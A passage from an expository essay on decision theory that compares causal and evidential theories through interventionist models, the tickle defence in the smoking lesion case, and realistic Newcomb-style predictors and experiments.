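Schwarz doubts that an intervention on the choice has to be possible at all. In causal modelling, an intervention requires a cause of the act that is independent of the act's other causes. Modellers call such a cause an *error term* when the graph leaves it out. In the supplement experiment, the researchers' payments are such a cause. In Newcomb's problem, whether such a cause exists depends on why the predictor is sometimes wrong. If the agent's disposition fully determines her choice, and the predictor is wrong only because it has imperfect evidence of that disposition, then nothing independent of the disposition affects the choice, and no intervention on the choice is possible. She still has a decision to make. Schwarz points out that robots face decisions too, and almost nobody thinks they have a free will that escapes prior causes.

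The predictor might instead make mistakes because the agent's disposition does not quite determine her act. Schwarz imagines random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles that sometimes make her reach for one box when she is disposed to take two. Since these fluctuations are independent of her disposition, they meet the technical definition of an intervention. But they are outside her control and do not depend on what she believes or wants. If we evaluate taking one box by conditioning on such an intervention, we are asking how well she would do if a twitch moved her hand, which would be a strange basis for advice about what to choose.

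Both objections assume, though Pearl's notation does not require it, that an intervention is an event that might really happen and that the agent could learn about. Vassend (2022) explains in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* that do(x) is an instruction to change the model, not an event in the original probability space, so nobody can condition on it. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes the change as replacing the equation for one variable and leaving the others as they are, and mentions David Lewis's idea that a minor "miracle" could set the variable's value. Even if an agent's disposition fully determines her choice, we can still use the equations to calculate what she would win by taking one box when the predictor had expected two.

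An interventionist who answers in this way gives up the claim that both theories use one formula. The causal theorist now recommends changing a model where the evidential theorist recommends conditioning on an event, and these are different operations. In Stern's view, Glymour and Meek's definition of an intervention already has this problem. They assume that in the unaltered situation the agent is certain not to intervene. Her interventions then have probability zero, and the usual definition of conditional probability does not cover probabilities conditional on them.

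Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, argues that intervention probabilities are conditional probabilities after all. Let c stand for a possible combination of values of the act's direct causes. In a causal model,

Pr(y | do(x)) = Σ Pr(y | x & c) × Pr(c),

where the sum runs over all such combinations. Everything on the right is an ordinary probability, provided that each combination of x and c is possible. Huber concludes that interventionist decision theory is a species of EDT, one in which the agent conditions on all her evidence, including the fact that she brings the act about herself.

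The equation is correct, but it doesn't settle the dispute. In Susan's case, the direct cause of her smoking is the lesion, which the formula weights by 0.2. Someone who learned only that Susan smokes would weight it by 0.5. The lower weight is appropriate only if Susan's choosing to smoke is no evidence that she has the lesion. An evidential theorist who thinks Susan's decisions have ordinary causes, including the lesion, will reject that assumption.

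### When the agent is unsure of the causal model

Schwarz's remaining objection, which he credits to Stern, applies even if agents can intervene freely. So far the agent has been certain of one causal model with known probabilities. Suppose instead that she divides her credence equally between two models. They have the same graph, in which the intervention has no causal connection to a good outcome, but they give different chances:

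| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Her credence in the model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that she intervenes to do A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of the good outcome | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Within each model, the intervention and the outcome are independent. Before she considers what she will do, her credence in the good outcome is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. By the same calculation, her credence that she will intervene to do A is also 0.5.

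Now she supposes that she does intervene to do A. That is much more likely in Model 1, so by Bayes' theorem her credence in Model 1 rises to

(0.9 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9,

and her credence in Model 2 falls to 0.1. The model she now favours is also the one in which the good outcome is likely. Her credence in the outcome becomes

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If she supposes that she does not do A, the same steps give 0.18. A formula that conditions on interventions therefore gives her a strong reason to do A, although she is certain that A has no effect on the outcome. Her uncertainty about the model reintroduces the correlation that the intervention was supposed to remove.

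Stern gives an everyday parallel in which two weather forecasters agree that rain in New Orleans has no causal connection to bad air in Shanghai. One puts the chance of each at 0.8 and the other at 0.4, and the listener thinks them equally likely to be right. If it then rains in New Orleans, the listener should trust the forecaster who gave the higher chances more, and her credence in bad air should rise from 0.6 to about 0.67. The Markov condition limits the chances within a model, but someone unsure which model is right can rationally have credences that lack the same independence. Stern says that Glymour and Meek mentioned a version of this difficulty without fully appreciating how serious it was for them.

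In *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), Stern repaired the theory by treating causal models as Lewis's dependency hypotheses. As Schwarz writes out the formula, the value of an act is

EU(A) = Σ Cr(K) × Σ Cr(O | do(A) & K) × V(O),

where K ranges over causal models and O over outcomes. The agent calculates the effect of an intervention within each model, then averages over the models using her unconditional credence in each. In the example, the good outcome gets a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for either act, and the reason to do A disappears. This is the same substitution that separates Lewis's formula from the evidential one. Stern also wanted to answer James Joyce's complaint that Lewis's hypotheses do not suit the limited descriptions with which people face real decisions. A causal model can cover just a handful of variables.

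Stern's later work explores a different answer, which would preserve Glymour and Meek's single formula. The correlation arose because the two models gave different chances of her doing A. If both had put that chance at 0.5, doing A would have been no evidence for either model, and her credence in the good outcome would have stayed at 0.5. Stern proves more generally that if an intervention has the same chance in every model, and is independent of the outcome in each, then it is also independent of the outcome in her credences. One way to guarantee that the chance is the same in every model is to require that an agent making a genuine choice be certain of her chance of choosing each option. A stronger requirement, which Stern calls "Chance Indifference", is that all her options have equal chances.

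Chance Indifference is hard to combine with a reliable predictor. If each act has a chance of one half and is independent of the prediction, the prediction is right half the time, whatever the predictor forecasts, so nobody could predict genuine choices with an accuracy of 0.9. Stern allows that the requirement may be naive. If it is false, Stern suggests, interventionists may have found a new argument against causal recommendations. They can avoid that conclusion by returning to the 2017 theory, which needs no assumption about the chances of choices, but they would then have to give up the evidential formula.

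### Whether interventions are needed at all

Stern's repair uses both unconditional credences over causal models and interventions within each model. Schwarz argued that the credences make the interventions redundant. In one of Schwarz's two models of Newcomb's problem the opaque box is certainly full, and in the other it is certainly empty, so the agent's act carries no information about the contents within either model. Taking both boxes therefore has the higher expected utility even with ordinary conditioning on the act. Without interventions, the agent's choice doesn't need an independent cause, so Schwarz's objections about missing error terms and muscle noise no longer apply. The result is in effect the theory of Lewis and Skyrms, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses.

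Schwarz partly withdrew this argument in *IDT again*, after a conversation with Stern. Causal modellers usually require every arrow in a graph to make some difference to the probabilities, a rule they call the *Minimality Condition*. If the box is certain to be empty in a model, the arrow from the prediction to the contents makes no difference, so the model breaks the rule. To satisfy it, the agent would need very unusual conditional probabilities or a single model in which the contents are uncertain. With a single model, averaging over models has no effect, so the argument for taking two boxes must rest entirely on interventions. But Schwarz thinks that the agent's decision can hardly count as an error term, since she should be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever she decides. He therefore doubts that Stern's theory recommends taking two boxes.

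That doubt has less force if do(x) is a change to the model. Even in a single model where the contents are uncertain, removing the arrow into the choice makes the million equally probable under both acts, so taking two boxes has the higher expected utility. The agent can remain confident that the predictor has foreseen her choice, because the calculation does not describe what she expects to happen. This seems the interventionist's best answer, and it meets the belief requirement. It also makes interventions essential to a theory that uses a single orthodox model, though Lewis and Skyrms don't need them because their hypotheses need not satisfy the Minimality Condition.

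On either approach, someone has to decide which variable the agent's choice sets. The graph for Newcomb's problem contains a disposition as well as an act. If the disposition determines the act, and the predictor reads it correctly 90% of the time, an intervention on the disposition leaves the arrow from the disposition to the prediction in place. The two options then have the same values as under the evidential formula, which favours taking one box. The rules for calculating interventions apply to both variables and do not determine which one an agent sets when she chooses.

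## Whether self-knowledge removes the correlation without causal theory

Interventionists reach the right answer about Susan by removing the arrow from the lesion to her smoking. Many evidential decision theorists think she can reach it without any causal theory, as long as she knows enough about herself. The lesion most plausibly makes people smoke by giving them an urge, and Susan can feel whether she has one. If she does, she already knows that she may well have the lesion, so smoking gives her no further bad news. Philosophers call this argument the *tickle defence*. If it works, evidential decision theory can ignore a misleading correlation too.

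### From the urge to the cancer

The defence assumes that the lesion influences smoking only through the urge. Among people who have the urge, those with the lesion are then no more likely to smoke than those without it:

Pr(smoke | urge & lesion) = Pr(smoke | urge & no lesion).

Probabilistic independence runs in both directions. If the lesion carries no information about smoking within this group, smoking carries none about the lesion:

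Pr(lesion | urge & smoke) = Pr(lesion | urge & abstain).

The risk of cancer depends only on the lesion, so smoking carries no information about cancer either:

Pr(cancer | urge & smoke) = Pr(cancer | urge).

The urge thus screens off smoking from cancer for anyone who knows she has the urge. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) derives the same result for a gene that causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes.

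Susan's earlier figures can be filled in to show this. Suppose that 87.5% of people with the lesion have an urge to smoke, and 12.5% of people without it. Of those with the urge, 90% smoke; of those without it, 10% do. Everyone would enjoy smoking equally. As before, 80% of people with the lesion smoke and 20% of the rest. Out of 10,000 people:

| | Number | With the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Urge, smoke | 2,475 | 1,575 (64%) |
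| Urge, abstain | 275 | 175 (64%) |
| No urge, smoke | 725 | 25 (3%) |
| No urge, abstain | 6,525 | 225 (3%) |

Half of all smokers have the lesion, compared with 6% of abstainers. But among people with the urge, the figure is 64% for both groups. If Susan notices an urge, her probability of cancer is therefore 57.6% whether or not she smokes. The evidential value of smoking is 10 − 57.6 = −47.6, and that of abstaining is −57.6. If she notices no urge, the values are 5.9 and −4.1. Smoking is better by 10 in both cases. The causal formula now gives the same values, because CDT also takes account of everything Susan knows, including whether she has the urge.

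The defence can also deal with a correlation without a common cause. Muggsy, the short man who would dislike smoking, was in danger of taking it up because not smoking was a sign of the cancer gene. If the smoking gene works through a desire to smoke, and he notices that he has no such desire, not smoking is no further evidence about either gene. But the defence doesn't help Cheryl, whose potassium deficiency makes her eat bananas without giving her a noticeable craving.

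Neal finds the defence "perhaps too clever". He suspects that people think Susan should smoke because they reason causally without noticing it, and that the defence is a later attempt to remove causation from that reasoning. He may be right about why people have this opinion, but EDT would still imply that Susan should smoke when she can feel the urge.

### Eells's extension to beliefs and desires

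The name comes from a thought experiment about Newcomb's problem, in which the agent's left little finger tickles exactly when the million is in the opaque box. An agent who felt the tickle would know what was in the box and would learn nothing more about it from her choice. Most agents have no such signal. In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has a substitute, a *metatickle*, a proposition describing her own beliefs and desires.

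Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the assumptions behind this. Eells supposed that a common cause can make a rational person perform an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act seem best. He also supposed that the agent believes this about herself. If she knows what she believes and wants, she then knows everything through which the common cause could be affecting her choice. With T for the metatickle, A for the act and S for the state correlated with it,

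Pr(S | A & T) = Pr(S | T).

Once the agent is certain of T, the evidential formula gives S the same weight for every act, just as the causal formula does. Eells concluded that EDT recommends smoking and also taking both boxes. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the modern form of EDT, reached a similar view without mentioning common causes. He held that an agent acts on the credences and desires she has at the end of deliberation, and that by then she learns nothing new from her act.

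Eells's conclusion about the boxes conflicts with the belief requirement for the same reason that Glymour and Meek's reading did. If the metatickle makes the agent's choice independent of the prediction, she can give the prediction the same probability R of being right for both acts only if R is one half. In Newcomb's problem as usually posed, R is above one half and nothing the agent knows about herself changes it, so she cannot have a complete metatickle. Neal likewise notes that Eells's assumption of universal rationality leads to probabilities that violate the requirement.

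This lets evidential theorists recommend smoking in the lesion case and taking one box in Newcomb's problem. On this view, Susan can detect the common cause through her urge to smoke before she acts, while the setup of Newcomb's problem rules out any comparable self-knowledge.

Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, uses the tickle defence in this narrower way. In his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, he argues that the two theories agree about medical cases when these are described realistically, because the condition would act through desires that the patient can recognise. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, the only realistic cases in which he accepts that the theories disagree are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two similar people treats her own choice as a sign of the other's. José Luis Bermúdez goes further, arguing that in any realistic case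 the agent could learn enough beforehand for the theories to agree, according to Gallow's review of an essay collection, *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by contrast, treats medical conditions with behavioural symptoms as realistic Newcomb problems, and considers such problems plentiful.

Ahmed also remarks, in a passage that Neal cites, that someone who can sense the tickle is not in a genuine smoking lesion case. If so, the smoking lesion case, where CDT's advice seems most obviously right, gives no reason to prefer CDT, because EDT gives the same advice in any realistic version. Causal theorists must either find a realistic case in which the agent can't detect the common cause or argue that an unrealistic case can support CDT.

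### How accurate introspection must be

In the calculation above, Susan knew for certain whether she had the urge. Suppose instead that introspection is right 90% of the time, whether or not a person has the urge, and that the mistakes are random. Susan thinks she has the urge. Among people who think so, 62% of smokers have the lesion, but only 20% of abstainers do. The evidential value of smoking is −45.9 and of abstaining −18.8, so EDT again recommends giving up a harmless pleasure.

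Introspection that is right 90% of the time is not enough for EDT to recommend smoking, because abstaining would be a sign that Susan had misread herself. Nearly three quarters of the people who think they have an urge and then abstain do not have one. With these figures, introspection has to be right slightly more than 99% of the time before EDT recommends smoking to someone who thinks she has an urge. Under CDT, smoking is worth 10 more than abstaining, however poor her introspection is.

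Philosophers disagree about whether a decision theory should assume such good self-knowledge. Ahmed suggests that nobody could apply a decision rule without knowing her own credences and utilities. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz calls this confused. Decision theory requires an agent to choose the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires, and she might do that reliably without knowing what they are. Huttegger takes the other side, arguing that an agent who uses a theory as a guide must have access to the quantities she needs for its calculations. Each is right about a different use of decision theory. An observer can use Susan's desires to judge whether she chose well, even if she misunderstands them, but Susan can't work through the evidential formula without some idea of what she wants.

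Lewis accepted that Eells's argument works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Their choices may have sources other than their beliefs and desires, or they may not be able to tell exactly how strong their beliefs and desires are. Huttegger replies that such people would find any decision theory hard to follow, including CDT, and that the fair comparison is between the best versions of the theories. This answers Lewis if the aim is to compare the theories as ideals, but it is less useful to Susan, who has to decide with the introspection she actually has.

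Ahmed also suggests that someone who didn't know about her desire to smoke could discover it by deliberating. As she became confident that she would smoke, she would infer that she had the desire, and smoking would then give her no further evidence of it. Schwarz objects that this happens too late. Until Susan is certain that she will smoke, smoking is still bad news. Once she is certain, she has already made up her mind, and the evidential value of not smoking is undefined.

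Schwarz offers a modified lesion case in which the agent's ignorance seems natural. The agent believes that a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that people with the gene would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. People without the gene have at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent lacks the gene but does not know this. She slightly prefers smoking, but would much rather avoid cancer. Since everyone with the gene smokes, abstaining would make her confident that she doesn't have it. EDT therefore recommends abstaining, while CDT recommends smoking. Schwarz is not completely sure that the case is coherent. If it is, EDT can give bad advice even when the gene affects smoking only through desire.

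A gene could also act after the agent has decided. Bas van Fraassen suggested a version in which it affects whether people who intend to smoke do so. Ahmed replies that the agent's real choice is then between not smoking and *trying* to smoke. Trying is not evidence of the gene, so EDT recommends it. Schwarz agrees with Ahmed.

### Whether deliberation can supply the knowledge

Eells and Jeffrey expected careful deliberation to supply the self-knowledge that the defence requires. Newcomb's problem is a demanding test of this, because self-knowledge must screen off almost all of the correlation between choice and prediction. EDT favours taking one box as long as the million is more probable given one box than given both by more than 0.001.

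In the 1980s Skyrms modelled an agent whose gap closes only as she becomes certain which act she will choose. While she is undecided the gap is wide, so she leans towards one box. The gap narrows as she becomes more certain, until the two acts have equal value. She stops deliberating there, almost sure that she will take one box.

Huttegger sees no reason for her to stop at that point, because while her choice is still correlated with the contents, more reflection might reveal something relevant. In his model the gap keeps shrinking when the acts are tied, and under fairly general conditions she ends up certain that she will take both boxes. This works if she acts "with integrity", by which he means that only her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she endorses determine her choice. It can fail if she believes that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can find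 out by thinking, and Huttegger grants that such a belief need not be irrational. So even in his model, introspection removes the correlation only if she believes that nothing hidden from her affects her choice.

Even if deliberation removes the correlation, a further difficulty remains. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) describes a man in a cinema who wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He believes that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too fast to notice consciously, if and only if there is popcorn for sale. He thinks he is very suggestible, so he takes going to the lobby as an almost certain sign that there is popcorn. Neither going nor staying dominates, because going is better if there is popcorn and worse if there is not.

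Suppose going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there is none, while staying is worth −2 if there is popcorn and 0 if there is none. His credence in popcorn is 0.01, but 0.9 given that he goes. The causal values are −9.8 for going and about 0 for staying. The evidential value of going is 8, so if he follows EDT, he becomes confident that he will go, and his credence in popcorn rises towards 0.9. If the correlation then disappears, as Eells expects, his credence in popcorn is 0.9 given either act, a value that only his own calculation produced, and going is still worth 8 to him.

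An evidential theorist could answer that an inclination produced by a calculation is not evidence of a message on the screen. But the man can use that answer only if he knows where his inclination came from, as well as what he believes and wants. Sobel also points out that smoking and taking both boxes are dominant acts, which made the defence look more general than it is. A dominant act has the higher expected utility once the conditional probabilities are equal, whatever their common value.

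### A lesion that affects the decision rule

So far the common cause has mostly affected choices through the agent's desires. Nozick also considered a common cause that affects how people decide. Two people with the same beliefs and desires can still choose differently if one follows CDT and the other EDT. If the lesion affects which theory someone finds convincing, knowing her own desires will not reveal whether she has it.

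Both Eells and Ahmed considered this possibility and rejected it. In a passage that Neal quotes, Ahmed argues that a realistic lesion would also cause smoking among people who have never heard of the correlation. For them CDT and EDT give the same advice, so a lesion that only inclined people towards one theory would not affect how much they smoked, and the lesion must therefore work in some other way. Eells thought that a rational agent's beliefs and desires settle which act is best, so the common cause can change those attitudes but not the rule she applies to them. In a passage that Khan quotes, Eells adds that the agent expects whatever made her rational, such as her training and genes, to have an overwhelming influence compared with the common cause.

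Neal answers with a story in which everybody once believed, wrongly, that smoking was correlated with cancer. They also believed that smoking did not cause cancer. Everyone wanted to smoke, but wanted much more to avoid cancer. Acting on these shared beliefs and desires, some people smoked and others abstained. Researchers later found that a real correlation had developed. Cancer rates did not differ in a trial that randomly assigned people to smoke or abstain, so smoking was not the cause. Interviews showed that smokers and abstainers had the same beliefs and desires. Everybody has since learned all this. The remaining explanation seems to be that a lesion causes cancer and also inclines people to a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking.

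Suppose 80% of people with the lesion use such a rule, and 20% of people without it. Even if Susan knows her beliefs and desires perfectly, she learns nothing about the lesion from them, because everybody has the same ones. The evidential values therefore return to −35.5 for smoking and −6.2 for abstaining, so EDT recommends abstaining.

The story avoids Ahmed's objection because everyone in it has heard of the correlation. Neal accepts the objection for the version Ahmed had in mind, where some people haven't heard of it. He also notes that Ahmed, writing about the Prisoner's Dilemma, allows that a common cause affecting how people deliberate could undermine the tickle defence.

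Eells's argument requires that everyone involved has already settled on the correct decision theory. Neal thinks that trying to be rational does not guarantee this. Many careful people have been wrong about Newcomb's problem for decades, whichever side is right. Someone with the lesion and someone without it could therefore follow different rules, each sincerely believing that her own is the rational one. This seems enough to answer Eells, since Susan needs only to believe that she or other people might have made such a mistake.

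Neal's story also defeats a version of the defence that doesn't assume agents know their own desires. As *Realistic Newcomb Problems* reconstructs it, Ahmed asks us to suppose that smoking is bad news, and that Susan knows that if she abstains, it will be because smoking is bad news. Abstaining would then show at most that she is inclined to follow EDT, which is no evidence about the gene, so smoking was not bad news after all. But in Neal's story the lesion affects which decision rule people follow, so being inclined to follow EDT is evidence about the lesion.

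If Susan were also certain beforehand that she followed EDT, she would already know that she probably lacked the lesion, and smoking would not make her think the lesion any more likely. But if everyone who followed EDT reasoned this way, they would all smoke, so they could not be the abstainers in the story. The reply is also unavailable to someone who is still deciding between the theories, because she finds out which rule she follows by deciding.

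Neal thinks that Susan should smoke here too. He compares her to someone who notices that people who reason well, by her own standards, get cancer more often than people who reason badly. It would be odd for that person to try to avoid cancer by reasoning badly. Neal offers this as an intuitive judgement and allows that an evidential theorist might not share it. The judgement is less secure than the one about the ordinary lesion, because the new case is much closer to Newcomb's problem, where the agents also have the same beliefs and desires but decide differently.

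EDT can therefore ignore misleading correlations too, but it does so reliably only if the agent's introspection is accurate and the common cause acts through attitudes she knows she has. A follower of CDT doesn't need that self-knowledge, though she does need to be right about what causes what. Someone who uses the tickle defence to justify both smoking and taking one box must also be prepared to abstain in Neal's story, where smoking is just as harmless.

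## Imperfect predictors that could be built

Neal's lesion story brings the medical case close to Newcomb's problem, but some philosophers doubt that anybody could face Newcomb's problem itself. Ahmed wrote in 2014 that it describes a science-fictional situation no real person will ever be in, even with a predictor who is right only 90% of the time. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation has all the features people naturally read into the story. Neal quotes both and tries to prove them wrong by describing a predictor that somebody could build today from ordinary biographical facts. In most of his examples it is right 70 to 80% of the time, far above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to recommend taking one box.

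### Doubts that anyone could face the problem

Real life does seem to contain choices of this kind. A voter who goes to the polls gains evidence that like-minded people are going too, although her own vote will almost certainly make no difference. A Calvinist who resists temptation gains evidence that she is among the saved, although she believes God settled the matter long ago. Gallow gives both examples, and adds that Bermúdez accepts that people face such choices but denies that EDT and CDT disagree about them or any other realistic case. According to Spencer's *Classical Philosophical Arguments*, a review of the same essay collection, Bermúdez holds that an ideal agent cannot face a Newcomb problem at all, while another contributor, Robert Grafstein, seems to think such problems are very common. Bermúdez closed by asking for a fully described case and a convincing explanation of how a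 rational person could come to have the conditional probabilities it requires.

Schwarz replies in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that only the agent's beliefs matter, so nobody has to build a predictor. He describes a case that an experimenter could stage. A woman has just swallowed a pill, and the experimenter tells her that it will stop her forming memories of the next few minutes. The experimenter shows her a transparent box containing $10 and an opaque box containing $1,000 or nothing. Whatever she takes will go to her favourite charity. He then says that she faced the same choice yesterday, also after taking the pill, and that he has put $1,000 in the opaque box today only if she took just the opaque box yesterday. She has watched him predict other people's choices this way day after day.

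The other people could be paid actors, and there may be no such pill. Schwarz thinks that many people in her position would still be more than 80% confident that the experimenter was telling the truth. With these prizes, EDT recommends taking one box at any accuracy above 50.5%, so EDT and CDT would give her different advice. The experiment only partly meets Bermúdez's challenge, because her beliefs may be reasonable but false. Neal wants participants whose belief that the predictor has accuracy R is true and based on good evidence.

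### Sorting people into categories

Neal's predictor exploits average differences between groups of people, which exist in almost everything they do. Philosophy graduate students probably differ from other people in how much they like popcorn and how well they play backgammon, so it would be a coincidence if they took one box exactly as often as everybody else. The predictor might therefore record whether each participant was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall, and has a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. These four yes-or-no facts give 16 categories. A fact can help the predictor without influencing the choice. Height, for example, is a clue to a participant's sex, which may be linked to how she chooses.

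The obvious method would be to forecast, for everyone in a category, whichever choice is more common there. A simple case with two categories shows what is wrong with that. The first category contains 80% of people, of whom 5% take one box. The second contains the other 20%, of whom 55% take one box. Out of 1,000 people:

| | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| First category (800 people) | 40 | 760 |
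| Second category (200 people) | 110 | 90 |
| Everyone | 150 | 850 |

The obvious method predicts that everyone in the first category will take both boxes and everyone in the second will take one. It correctly predicts the choices of 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73.3%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89.4%). But Newcomb's problem, as Neal defines it, requires the same accuracy for both groups.

The predictor can equalise the two by randomising. Suppose it forecasts one box for everyone in the second category and, in the first, for a randomly chosen fraction p. It is then right about 40p + 110 of the one-boxers and 760(1 − p) of the two-boxers. The accuracies are equal when

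(40p + 110) / 150 = 760(1 − p) / 850.

The solution is p = 0.139, which makes both sides 0.770. Neal shows that no other way of randomising over these two categories gives a higher equal accuracy.

Over all 1,000 people, the obvious method is right 87% of the time and the randomised one 77%, so the predictor must make more mistakes overall to make the two accuracies equal. At R = 0.77, the evidential value of taking one box is 770,000 and that of taking both is 231,000.

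For any number of categories, let w be a category's share of the population, q the proportion of its members who take one box, and p the probability with which the predictor forecasts one box for a member. The two accuracies are

one-boxers: Σ pqw / Σ qw

two-boxers: Σ (1 − p)(1 − q)w / Σ (1 − q)w,

where the sums run over the categories. The predictor chooses the values of p that make both equal to R.

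To do this it has to know q for each category, and people's answers to a hypothetical question may be a poor guide to what they would do with real money. Neal's solution is dishonest but feasible. The predictor convinces a first sample of people that its accuracy is, say, 0.8, perhaps by bribing others to pose as satisfied former participants. It then calculates from their choices the accuracy it could actually have achieved. If this is lower than 0.8, it tells a new sample a lower figure, and repeats the process until the accuracy it claims matches the accuracy it can achieve. From then on it can make genuine predictions. The figure could conceivably keep falling until it reached one half, in which case no honest predictor would be possible. Neal thinks this unlikely, since there is little reason to expect people to become less predictable when told that the predictor is less accurate.

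### Accuracy over the population and accuracy for one participant

A predictor's accuracy over the population is the share of one-boxers, and the share of two-boxers, that it predicts correctly. The belief requirement concerns a participant's personal accuracy, which is the probability that the prediction was right about *her*. Her personal accuracy may differ from the population accuracy because she knows things about herself that are not true of most participants.

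They differ widely in a story from *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019). An oracle named Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, interviews two contestants on a game show. A single parent takes one box and wins the million, while a group of philosophy students in the audience scoff at her for leaving $1,000 behind. Their classmate plays next, and Cassandra has asked her only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Viger and his co-authors favour taking one box, and the story makes fun of the student. But as Neal points out, she could have worked out in advance that the box was empty, because she knew what Cassandra had asked and what philosophy students tend to do. Her choice gave her no further information about the contents, so EDT would also have told her to take both boxes.

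The same thing can happen with the two categories above. Suppose a participant knows that she belongs to the first category and that the predictor forecasts one box for 13.9% of its members, chosen at random. Her probability of getting the million is then 0.139 whether she takes one box or both. The prediction is right with probability 0.139 if she takes one box and 0.861 if she takes both, although across the population the probability is 0.770 for either choice. The evidential values are 139,000 for one box and 140,000 for both, so evidential and causal decision theory both recommend taking both boxes.

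Now suppose she knows all these figures but not which category she is in. This is quite possible if the categories depend on something like brain volume or a gene. Taking one box is then evidence that she belongs to the second category, as 110 of the 150 one-boxers do. Her probability that the prediction is right, given that she takes one box, is

(40/150) × 0.139 + (110/150) × 1 = 0.770.

If she takes both, she probably belongs to the first category, and the probability is

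(760/850) × 0.861 + (90/850) × 0 = 0.770.

She meets the belief requirement, and the theories again give different recommendations. Her choice is correlated with the contents of the box only because it is evidence of her category.

In a third case, she knows her category and how large each category is, but not how people in her category tend to choose. Such ignorance is plausible. Stalnaker, in a passage Neal quotes, recalled that when he first heard of the problem he thought nearly everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be about 90% accurate by always predicting that. If a participant is unsure how people like her choose, her own choice is some evidence of how they do, and therefore of what was predicted for her.

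Neal calculated how strong that evidence is when R is 0.7 and there are two categories. His participant begins by treating every one-boxing rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each category. She then rules out the pairs of rates that would make an accuracy of 0.7 impossible. After choosing, she gives more weight to rates that make her own choice more likely. Her probability that the prediction was right turns out to be the same whether she takes one box or two:

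| Shares of the two categories | If she is in the larger | If she is in the smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.727 | 0.660 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.717 | 0.631 |

When the categories are the same size, nothing distinguishes them, so knowing which one she is in makes no difference. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the figure is 0.727 for a member of the larger category and 0.660 for a member of the smaller. Their weighted average is still 0.700.

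Strictly, then, she fails to meet the belief requirement whenever the shares are unequal, so Neal relaxes it to allow small departures from R. He could have relaxed it much further and the theories would still disagree. EDT favours one box whenever the million is more than 0.001 more probable given one box than given both. For a member of the smaller category in the second row, those probabilities are 0.660 and 0.340. Neal's most lopsided example is a participant who has different expectations about the two categories and belongs to the smaller one. She should be 76.9% confident that the prediction was right if she takes one box, but 28.7% confident if she takes both. The million then has a probability of 0.769 given one box and 0.713 given both, and EDT still favours one box by about 55,000.

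Private knowledge is a more serious threat. A participant may know that she has read Nozick's paper, or that thinking about the boxes has given her a headache, and the predictor may know neither. In one of Neal's calculations, such a fact puts her in a minority of 20% that the predictor cannot identify, and her figure falls from 0.7 to about 0.56. She might also think of an argument for taking both boxes so clever and unusual that it could not have been predicted from statistics about her category. The predictor can reduce these worries by keeping its categories secret, because she then can't rule out that her oddity is typical of her category.

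This seems a fair answer to Bermúdez's challenge. He assumed that a realistic agent could find out what she needed to know about the prediction, but a predictor can withhold the information. Most people would not repeat the predictor's whole survey, though a determined participant could, and for her the two theories might well agree. Neal concedes that only a trial could show whether real participants would meet the belief requirement, and that nobody is likely to run one. But he needs only a case that people can easily imagine without assuming anything fantastic.

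### An experiment with a pretended predictor

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, came close to staging a Newcomb problem. Forty participants first answered several dozen questions about Prisoner's Dilemma games, earning points that they could exchange for money. The experimenters then offered them a final chance to earn points, and said that a program recently developed at MIT had predicted each participant's choice from her earlier answers. One box held 20 points and the other held either 250 or none. According to the experimenters, 92% of those who had taken only the uncertain box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who had taken both. On those figures, the evidential value of taking only the uncertain box is 230 points, and that of taking both is 62.5. In the experiment, 65% of participants took only the uncertain box and 35% took both.

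Neal gives several reasons why this was not a true Newcomb problem. The program did not exist, so the participants' belief in its record was false. Its claimed accuracy was 92% for one-boxers but 83% for two-boxers, though he regards this as a minor problem. Only about a dollar was at stake, so participants may have cared more about something else, such as testing the program. They also had little time to think, since the whole session took about 40 minutes. Nobody knows whether they had good reason to apply the program's record to themselves.

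Ahmed objected instead that the participants might have taken the program to be detecting their initial inclinations, which they could feel. By the tickle defence, EDT would then also recommend taking both boxes. Neal sees little reason to think the participants believed the program worked this way. Schwarz holds that they arguably did face Newcomb's problem, because facing it only requires believing that somebody has predicted one's choice. The false claims about the program count against the experiment only if that belief must also be true.

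The program was invented, but the participants' answers contained enough information to build a real one. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. They chose the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably be less accurate for new people. The result still suggests that a category predictor could beat the 50.05% accuracy that EDT requires.

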